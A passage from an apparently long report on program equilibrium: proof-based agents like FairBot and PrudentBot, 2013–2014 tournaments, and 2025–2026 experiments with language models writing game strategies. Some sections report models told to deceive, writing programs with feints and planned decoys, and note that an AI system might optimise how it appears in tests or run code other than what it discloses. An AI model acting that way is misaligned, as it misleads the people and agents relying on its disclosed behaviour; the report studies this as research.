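- **Cooperation test.** Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test.** A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

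PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom saying that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The DefectBot test needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that FairBot defects has to assume consistency, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself.

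If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic (PA) for both tests, FairBot and another PrudentBot would both fail the DefectBot test. If it used PA+1 for both, two PrudentBots would still fail each other's DefectBot test, because proving that either one defects against DefectBot would require the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. The DefectBot test therefore has to use a stronger system than the cooperation test.

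With the systems arranged this way, FairBot passes the DefectBot test, and Peano Arithmetic can verify this. Only the cooperation test remains, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when FairBot's cooperation is provable. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate, as it did for two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot.

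The table gives the payoffs for every match, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| DefectBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot earns a total of 11 over the four matches in its row, compared with 10 for FairBot, 7 for DefectBot and 6 for CooperateBot in theirs. PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each of these opponents.

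Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting CooperateBot can seem like a vice because people imagine it as a person. In their example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't, and its behaviour doesn't depend on what the host decides. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they should infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

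### Working out a match without searching for proofs

A short calculation can find these outcomes without a search through proofs, because all four programs in the table are modal agents, a class defined by Barasz and colleagues. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against it and against simpler modal agents. The exact-copy program is not a modal agent, because it responds differently to two programs that behave alike but have different texts.

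The calculation uses provability logic, which *A primer on provability logic* describes as propositional logic with an added symbol for "provable". It also uses a Kripke model, a set of imaginary worlds in which each statement is true or false. Here the worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "φ is provable" is true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement counts as provable there, even a contradiction. This world represents the possibility that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't disprove. In world 1, Peano Arithmetic is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and so on. A program's actual move is the one it makes in all sufficiently high worlds.

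When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot defects in every world. In world 0, "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates. In world 1, the statement is not provable because it is false in world 0, so FairBot defects. The same holds in every higher world, so FairBot's real move is to defect.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate in world 0 because everything is provable there. In world 1, each FairBot's cooperation is provable because it is true in world 0, so both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies in every later world.

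| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 3 and above | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Peano Arithmetic proves a statement of this kind exactly when the statement is true in every world, and PA+1 proves it exactly when it is true in every world from world 1 up. The table therefore confirms that PA+1, but not Peano Arithmetic, can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

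The calculation always ends. As one moves up the worlds, a statement of the form "φ is provable" can change from true to false but never back. Each match involves only finitely many such statements, and once none of them changes from one world to the next, none will change in any later world. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out matches this way.

Each world's moves depend only on lower worlds, so there is exactly one solution. This removes the ambiguity that van der Hoek and colleagues found when both players adopt the rule "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate", which has two consistent outcomes. Changing the condition to "you provably cooperate" leaves only one.

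### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, which isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some test of this kind to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. If a modal agent X's move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's move against X, and X and FairBot cooperate with each other, then X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

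FairBot cooperates with X only if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Given such a proof, Peano Arithmetic also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X has no other information about these two opponents, so it makes the same move against both. PrudentBot can tell them apart because FairBot defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot doesn't.

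### Why no program is best against every opponent

No program X does as well as possible against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to defect against X and cooperate with all other programs. This agrees with the impossibility results of Anderlini and Canning for Turing machines. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to avoiding the problem by allowing only modal agents, which can't single out a program by its text.

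A modal agent can reward behaviour that is normally foolish. TrollBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot earns only 1. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

A program that is safe against modal agents may still be exploitable by other programs. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents, JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot. But a program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with one particular version of FairBot's source code and defecting against everything else.

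Every modal agent has limited powers of prediction. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants, called WaitFairBots, which defect in every world up to some number K and can cooperate only in higher ones. Suppose X is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot in every world from world n upward, and K is at least n. The WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot up to world K, so X defects in world K. The WaitFairBot cooperates in higher worlds only if X cooperated in world K, so it defects there too. Both programs therefore defect, although PrudentBot and an ordinary FairBot would have cooperated. If X starts defecting against DefectBot only in a later world, a larger K produces the same result.

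Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough against the opponents it is likely to meet, since nobody is likely to write TrollBot except to make a point. They leave open whether "optimal" can be usefully defined to reflect this.

### Proof searches with a length limit

FairBot as defined above is not strictly a program, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. A real FairBot has to stop after checking all proofs up to some length k. Löb's theorem as stated then doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the proof of cooperation might be longer than k.

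Oesterheld credits Andrew Critch with showing in 2019 that FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate. Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose a formal system proves, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

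Roughly, f(k) must grow faster than the logarithm of k, with an allowance for the extra length needed to prove that a proof exists. The logarithm comes in because a proof about a particular limit k has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits to write. A limit of a million characters, for example, has only seven digits. The rest of the argument is the same for every k. For FairBot, f(k) is k itself, so a high enough limit leaves plenty of room for the proof.

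The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given limit is high enough. The threshold depends on the formal system, how compactly that system can express facts about programs, and the length of the opponent's code, because a proof about the opponent has to refer to that code.

Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to hold for programs with suitable limits. Oesterheld is more cautious about PrudentBot, for which it matters more which proofs are searched and some problems remain open. When proof length is limited, Peano Arithmetic can in principle prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot by going through every short text and confirming that none is a proof that DefectBot cooperates. But this proof would be far too long for PrudentBot to find.

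### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Later work found simpler ways to achieve cooperation. *Some constructions for proof based cooperation without Loeb* presents five related constructions and describes a player, Alice, who looks for a proof that *if* she cooperates, Bob will too. This requirement is weaker than FairBot's. Oesterheld attributes a program of this kind to Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022).

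Suppose Alice cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves "if Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates", and Bob follows the same rule with the names exchanged.

1. Suppose Alice cooperates. Then the statement she was looking for is provable.
2. Peano Arithmetic can verify this, so it is provable that Alice cooperates.
3. It is then also provable that if Bob cooperates, Alice cooperates, because she cooperates in any case.
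4. This is the statement Bob was looking for, so Bob cooperates.

These steps can be carried out in Peano Arithmetic, so it proves "if Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates". Alice therefore cooperates, and Bob does too by the same argument.

Another route uses Payor's lemma, named after James Payor. It says that if S proves "□(□φ implies φ) implies φ", then S proves φ. The proof is short:

1. If φ is true, then "□φ implies φ" is true as well. So if φ is provable, "□φ implies φ" is provable.
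2. By the assumption, φ is then true. So S proves "□φ implies φ".
3. By checking, S proves □(□φ implies φ). The assumption then gives φ.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs no self-referential sentence, and it doesn't use checking from inside.

To apply the lemma, let φ be "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true. When all the players use this rule, the assumption of the lemma holds, so they all cooperate, however many there are. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proves this result using the method of worlds. The same method shows that a program of this kind defects against DefectBot in every world above 0.

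The proof is shorter, but the rule for cooperating is more complicated. These programs also don't replace PrudentBot, because they use no third party and cooperate with CooperateBot.

### Proof-based programs against simulating programs

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that their programs can still cooperate. An example is FairBot playing against Oesterheld's earlier program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

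If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program certainly cooperates, because it does so in both cases. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program does. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that if the simulating program's cooperation is provable, the program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic then proves that the program cooperates. FairBot finds this proof, so both programs cooperate.

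The original PrudentBot defects against the simulating program, which fails its DefectBot test by cooperating with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changes the test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate.

Peano Arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld gives each program an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the simulating program can cooperate unconditionally when the first three bits are 0. The proofs then need only two cases, one where the string begins with three zeros and one where it doesn't.

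Oesterheld's theorem covers FairBot, the modified PrudentBot, the simulating program and the program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of these programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. The theorem mostly leaves out limits on proof length, so it shows that the methods are compatible in principle but doesn't give limits that would work in practice.

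### Cost and transparency

The most obvious objection is that searching through all proofs up to a useful length would take far too long. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that the programs could give each other proofs along with their source code. Each program would then only have to check a proof, which is much faster than finding one. Players could also agree to submit modal agents written as logical formulas, whose moves the method of worlds can calculate quickly. Both remedies require the players to agree on a format in advance, but not on an exact program.

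Proof-based cooperation also assumes that each program sees the code its opponent will really run. A player who could show one program and run another would show FairBot and run DefectBot. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the 2014 paper, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that access to an opponent's source code would be unusual even among artificial agents. They study it as an extreme case of the normal situation, in which players have some information about each other. More realistic players would be uncertain about each other's programs and would combine proof with evidence from experience. LaVictoire and colleagues think their results may extend to such players to the extent that deduction remains important in the players' reasoning.

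Both versions of the paper answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. They list the reliable exchange of code and the length of the computations as the most artificial assumptions. They say that the agents bear little resemblance to people, who can't read each other nearly so well, and that applying the theorems to governments or companies isn't straightforward. According to both versions, the theorems show that a better approach to such decisions is possible, but not practical.

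The Prisoner's Dilemma is also easy in one respect, because mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot still have to settle on one, and that proof search doesn't provide a way to choose.

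## Experiments with players who read each other's programs

The theorems about program games show which outcomes programs can sustain, but not whether the people or machines who write the programs would arrive at those outcomes. LessWrong users ran a small test of this in 2013, and researchers have since run larger ones with language models.

### The 2013 tournament

Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A function that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if that function had defected. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

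The rules prevented the simplest program equilibrium, in which programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Entrants couldn't copy each other's code, and programs didn't play themselves. Because there was only one prize, entrants also had a reason to lower each other's scores, unlike players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

Twenty-one people entered the tournament. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), the top three programs all ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times, which changed the ranking.

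| Entrant | What the program did | First run | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Copied opponents that passed a test for correct quining | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected with probability 0.8 | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponents | 34 | 34.4 |
| So8res | Simulated its opponents | 33 | 32.9 |
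| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |

The first run depended heavily on luck. Three people had submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28, while only five points separated first place from fourth. In the reruns, the three CooperateBots' average scores differed by less than 0.1. Three of the four most elaborate programs finished in the top five. The other, a loose imitation of PrudentBot, came fourteenth because a bug made it crash whenever it simulated a program that ran other code.

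However, the reruns don't show that reading code led to cooperation. Quinn's program defected against everyone except the CooperateBots, and selbram's never cooperated in the first run. Both did well because many entries cooperated with programs that didn't cooperate in return. Selbram had expected more opponents that copy, and therefore more mutual cooperation. Quinn's nine-second wait was meant to make opponents that simulated the program run out of time, so that they would lose a point and Quinn would gain nothing.

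Random programs were hard to predict by simulation because the simulation and the real game used separate random draws. A program that simulated a coin-tosser once and copied the result cooperated half the time, regardless of what the coin-tosser did in the real game. The tournament gave little evidence about cooperation by proof, since even the imitation of PrudentBot relied on simulation.

### The 2014 tournament

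The next tournament used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs could run each other but couldn't read each other's code. *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* set matches of 100 rounds, with low-scoring programs eliminated after each round-robin.

The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times with eleven programs. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout and tied. All three used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would. DefectBot was always eliminated in the first round-robin.

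In a game of known length, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so players have a reason to defect there, then in the round before, and so on. A program that can simulate its opponent can punish such a defection in advance. One participant gave the example of a program that defects forever after any defection. In round 98 it also simulates rounds 99 and 100, and defects immediately if the opponent would defect in either.

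The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. An opponent that plans to defect in round 100 therefore earns at most 1, instead of 3, in each of the last three rounds. Defecting in round 98 gains 2 but loses at least 4 afterwards. The best response is to cooperate for all 100 rounds, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

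It's unclear how much of the tournament's cooperation came from simulation. A version of tit-for-tat that never simulated anyone had the second-highest average score in the first round-robin, although it never reached the final.

### Whether language models can predict programs

Language models can read and write code, which makes larger experiments possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well twelve models could predict what a program would do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

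The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. It still scored 84 per cent after the researchers removed the comments and scrambled the names in the code, so its accuracy didn't depend only on labels such as "TitForTat". Mistral Small, a weaker model, scored 40 per cent when it answered immediately and 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Always giving the more common answer would score at least 50 per cent.

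The models did worse on the 85 programs that randomize, but this is partly because of the test. A program that defects with probability 0.05 in each round has about a 60 per cent chance of cooperating in all ten, so even a perfect reader would often give the wrong answer. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The test also leaves out the hardest part of a program game, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't predict what anyone else will do.

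### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs that played against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy received the opponent's previous program and the results so far, and wrote a new program. That program received the opponent's current code and played ten rounds. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

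The experiments used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The model received one of three instructions: to maximize its score, to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, or to maximize it using deception where useful.

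All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative type. The deceptive type exploited cooperative agents to some extent but did not do much better than its opponents overall. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponents' logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often. Another model, GPT-4o, classified these tactics after reading each agent's private plan as well as its code, so it could count a feint that would not have fooled an opponent.

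The code of one deceptive program for the Coin Game did not match its plan. The plan was to predict the opponent's next move, choose the best reply, and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program predicted and replied but had no decoy. It also contained a copy of the opponent's rule from the previous stage and never read the opponent's current code.

Programs generally used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat is common in language models' training data and needs only the history of moves, the programs' cooperation is weak evidence that models can find equilibria that depend on reading code.

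In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked more directly for programs that read code. They told another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In ten matches between independently written programs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that models can write programs that avoid the exact-copy program's sensitivity to wording. But the researchers also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, and they did not test the programs against opponents designed to exploit them.

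For the evolutionary test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs between the three types to calculate how a mixed population would change if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the type that simply maximized its score took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three types of agent, not every program a player could submit. A better test would keep one player's program fixed and search widely for a program that gives the other player a higher payoff.

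### Searching for a best response

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, did search for best responses. In their method, o4-mini reads the opponent's program, writes a program in response, tests it and revises it using the errors and payoffs. The two players take turns doing this.

In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. One of these, the Climbing Game, has an equilibrium worth 11 to each player and another worth 7. If only one player switches from the second equilibrium to the action for the first, both get −30, so taking turns to best-respond would never get them from 7 to 11. The programs earned 11 from the start, probably more because of the opening program the model chose than because of any gain from reading code.

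In a harder task, two agents had to meet at food items on a grid and collect them together. Individual attempts came close to the best score, but the average was unstable and fell towards the end. The method keeps the best pair of programs it has found, which here came from step 16.

We can learn little about program equilibrium from these experiments. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its own, but the finished programs don't read each other. The players also have the same interests, so neither can gain by exploiting the other.

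### Strategies written in English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short English documents. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the recipient or keeps everything. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles, for a total of 81 decisions.

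Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43, so receiving one share makes up for giving five.

| Strategy | Rule for sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who are too generous | 59.01 |
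| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

The first three were the only strategies that no other strategy in the tournament weakly dominated. However, conditional cooperators sometimes failed to cooperate with each other. The coalition doesn't share with Generous, so Chivalry doesn't share with the coalition, and the coalition doesn't share with Chivalry in return.

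The ranking depends on how players value the money. If 60 units were worth twice as much as 30, sharing would add no value, and cooperation would lose its advantage. Even with the original values, everyone playing Selfish is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing alone.

When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule is consistent with both players sharing and with both refusing, as it is for two true FairBots. The language model chose to share, partly because it considered reciprocal strategies cooperative in spirit. Two other models agreed with the original judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. This shows that models read the documents in similar ways, but it doesn't mean the rule requires Mirror to share.

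Glass also describes CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues. It tests language models in social dilemmas with repeated play, reputations, mediators or binding contracts. Models that reason better defect more readily in one-shot games. Glass suggests that the same reasoning would lead them to cooperate conditionally if players could read each other's strategies. The dictator experiment doesn't test this, because its models interpreted strategies and had no payoffs of their own to maximize.

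### A threshold for selfish learning

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players who learn as many AI systems do, by making small changes to numerical parameters. Each player's behaviour depends on both players' parameters. Player i chooses a number θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the opponent's number, σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and the coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number.

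Suppose both players start at θ = 0, where each cooperates with probability one half. If one player raises θ slightly, that player's probability of cooperating rises by a small amount x, and the opponent's rises by γx. With this report's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 3. The player's expected payoff therefore changes by −x + 3γx. This is positive when γ is above 1/3, so selfish learners who start near θ = 0 initially move towards cooperation in that case and towards defection when γ is below 1/3.

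The general formula for the threshold is γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S). R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/7. Todorov and colleagues derived the formula, and their simulations of four games closely matched it.

The result concerns only the direction of learning near the starting point, and learners can approach cooperation that isn't an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7 and θ limited to the range from −5 to 5, each player earns almost 3 from mutual cooperation at θ = 5. If one player switches to −5, that player cooperates with probability 0.18 and the opponent with probability 0.82, so the player who switched earns about 3.9. At γ = 1.5, mutual cooperation passes the researchers' test for equilibrium.

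The players also don't choose γ in the basic model. When the researchers let players learn how strongly to respond to each other, the players reliably cooperated if the coupling started above the threshold, but not if it started at zero. An earlier experiment by A. Hutter (2020) likewise found that transparent learning agents did not converge to cooperation.

### When the disclosed program may not be the one that runs

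In all these experiments, the organisers or researchers made sure that each player's moves came from the strategy it disclosed. Deceptive players could write misleading code, but they couldn't show FairBot and run DefectBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency as one of their study's limitations. Glass notes that, outside the game, people would have to infer an AI system's strategy from tests, and the system might be optimising how it appears in those tests.

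An experiment could address this by sometimes letting players replace their program after disclosing it. Opponents would then have to decide how much to trust what they read, and researchers could measure how often players still cooperate as replacement becomes more likely. They could also compare ways of verifying that the disclosed program is the one that runs.

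## Citations and the record of who built on whom

Economists and the safety community have often worked on the same problems, but similar results don't show that either group learned from the other. An author may cite an earlier work as background, use its theorem in a proof, or change the direction of their research because of it. We can tell from the proof whether the author needed the theorem, but we need dates or the author's own account to tell whether the work changed their research.

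### How LessWrong learned of program equilibrium

Slepnev posted on LessWrong as cousin_it (*Is there only one FairBot?* connects the name to him). In *Reformalizing PD* (2009), he proposed a program that cooperates with any opponent whose code begins with the same block of text as its own, even if the rest of the code differs. Howard had made a similar point in 1988.

In 2010, Slepnev moved on to programs that search for proofs, with *AI cooperation in practice*. He presented the harder of its two puzzles as a formal version of a strategy suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wanted more than a comparison of texts because, he wrote, a human-made AI and an alien one might have completely different code.

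In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*, posted on 30 July 2012, Slepnev wrote that about a month earlier he had accidentally found existing academic work on cooperation between programs that recognize each other's code. He listed papers by Tennenholtz (2004), Fortnow (2009), and Peters and Szentes (2012). As far as he could remember, he found Fortnow's paper while looking for work on decisions with limited computation time.

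He had searched for such work, but with the wrong keywords. LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, had also searched at his request and missed these papers. They were not obscure, since *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, had published the one by Peters and Szentes.

The story was embarrassing for Slepnev, so he had little reason to invent it. He wrote that it gave him a "mini-crisis of faith" and was a large part of the motivation for his previous post, *Should you try to do good work on LW?* (5 July 2012). That post advised people who wanted to do important work not to write for LessWrong alone.

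A draft paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, supports Slepnev's account. Its first theorem is that two copies of the exact-copy program are in equilibrium, and he describes its contents as "math results developed on LW". He cites no academic work on program games, so he probably wrote the draft before the discovery. The draft and the July post suggest that the safety community had rediscovered several academic ideas.

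| Idea | Academic work | Safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with an identical program | McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Tennenholtz (2004) | Slepnev |
| A folk theorem for programs | Tennenholtz (2004) | Slepnev, for two players |
| Coordinating random choices | Fortnow (2009) | Fallenstein |
| Cooperating by proof, using Löb's theorem | None that Slepnev could find | Slepnev |

Tennenholtz's version of the folk theorem holds for any number of players, but another LessWrong user had shown that Slepnev's failed for more than two.

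Academics clearly have priority for the exact-copy program, by about 25 years, but not for Löbian cooperation. Slepnev posted his proof-searching programs two years before he came across the academic papers, so those papers can't have given him the idea. He believed academics had not discovered Löbian cooperation, but added that he might easily be wrong.

### Game theory in the 2014 and 2015 papers

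By 2014 the safety community had read much more. Barasz, LaVictoire and colleagues cited 20 works, 12 of them about game theory. These include the three papers Slepnev had found and work by Binmore, Howard, McAfee, Anderlini and Canning. Their subtitle also uses Tennenholtz's term "program equilibrium".

But none of the 12 supplies a theorem for their proofs, which rely on Löb's theorem and results about provability logic from an introduction by the logician Per Lindström. They quote Binmore for the idea that machines might exchange Gödel numbers before a game. They mention Anderlini and Canning in only one sentence, for earlier results about why no program is best against every opponent.

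The papers by Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz matter more to the argument. Barasz and colleagues use the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and they offer their own programs as a remedy for its sensitivity to wording. They warn that a population of CliqueBots would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. The three earlier papers gave them a standard example and a framework, but Slepnev had already described the problem in 2010.

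They say they were inspired by alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory that philosophers and others had proposed for Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a second, smaller sum on the table. Newcomb's problem, like the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, involves a choice that someone else has predicted.

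Fallenstein and colleagues used Binmore in a similar way in 2015. They quoted his claim that a machine can't predict its opponents perfectly while taking part in the game, and offered reflective oracles as a way around the difficulty. Fallenstein and Christiano, two of the three authors, had already quoted from the same passage in the 2014 paper. Binmore may have influenced how they saw the problem, but they don't say so in either paper, and Fallenstein's first post on the subject approached it through set theory.

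The proof that reflective oracles exist depends on Ky Fan's theorem, which extends the Kakutani theorem that Nash used in his own existence proof. This common source in pure mathematics explains part of the resemblance between reflective oracles and Nash's proof, without any borrowing from economics.

### How Kalai and Lehrer's problem reached the safety community

Kalai and Lehrer had a larger effect, although the 2015 paper doesn't mention the grain-of-truth problem. It suggests future work combining reflective oracles with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that might have produced the data. Fallenstein and Taylor did this with Nate Soares the same year, and also applied the oracles to AIXI.

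In 2016 Fallenstein and Taylor worked with Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, to apply reflective oracles to a problem from economics about Bayesian players. They cited it as one of the open problems in a list Hutter had published in 2009, and thanked Hutter for comments. The problem thus seems to have reached the safety community through a theorist of artificial intelligence. It gave researchers a new use for a tool they had built for other reasons. Among the cases considered here, this is the best evidence that economics changed the safety community's research.

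Kalai and Lehrer's theorem mainly provided the problem for the 2016 paper, and Wyeth and colleagues later used it as a step in their proof. The 2016 paper mentions Nachbar's and Foster and Young's impossibility results in passing, but the later paper has a section on how reflective oracles avoid them.

Both papers include a short dictionary that translates machine learning terms into game theory terms, such as "deterministic policy" into "pure strategy", evidently in the hope that game theorists would read the papers.

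### Influence on later academic work

Oesterheld's work is the clearest example of influence in the other direction. He called his simulating program the ε-grounded FairBot. His article appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had published Howard's article in 1988 and one of Anderlini's in 1990. In 2024 Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the program to games with more players and compared the results with Tennenholtz's folk theorem, so their work draws on both traditions.

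In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld, both computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed developing a game theory for highly advanced AI agents. They argued that interactions between AI systems can be disastrous, and that such agents differ in some ways from the players game theorists usually study.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by a Google team, uses reflective oracles in one of its two ways of giving agents a grain of truth. This technical dependence counts for more than a mention in a list of related work, but it shows influence on artificial intelligence research, not on economics.

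The connections are looser in the experiments of 2025 and 2026. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner described their outcomes as approximate versions of Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. Glass's strategy Mirror resembles FairBot, but reciprocity is a familiar idea, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing. Todorov and colleagues' threshold for selfish learning does not depend on any theorem from either tradition.

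Economists who study learning or beliefs show much less sign of influence. Most of the work on type spaces and the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox came too early to cite reflective oracles. Harsanyi wrote in 1967, Mertens and Zamir in 1985, and Brandenburger and Keisler in 2006. Norman's theorem on Bayesian learning came six years after Leike and colleagues' paper, and Fukuda's universal belief spaces came even later. Both could have used reflective oracles, but neither depends on them. Norman and Fukuda may still have known of them, since their questions didn't require an oracle.

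### Work that the safety community did not cite

None of the 2015 paper's 19 references is a study of type spaces or the grain-of-truth problem. This is a gap, because a comparison with Harsanyi's types would have made it easier to see what the oracle added. The main papers of 2014, 2016 and 2024 don't cite Harsanyi, Mertens and Zamir, or Brandenburger and Keisler either.

Wyeth and colleagues also cite no work on learning by an economist later than Nachbar's 2005 article. They omit Noguchi's positive result of 2015, which Norman describes, and Norman's own work. Both are relevant to the claim by Wyeth and colleagues that only small classes of strategies were known to contain a grain of truth, although neither provides the kind of class that they construct.

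A missing citation doesn't necessarily mean that an author didn't know the work. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a theorem about Nash equilibrium without citing Nash's 1950 paper, but they obviously knew of his result, and they cite a textbook on game theory. Authors often leave out work they consider common knowledge, and a short conference paper has little room for related literature.

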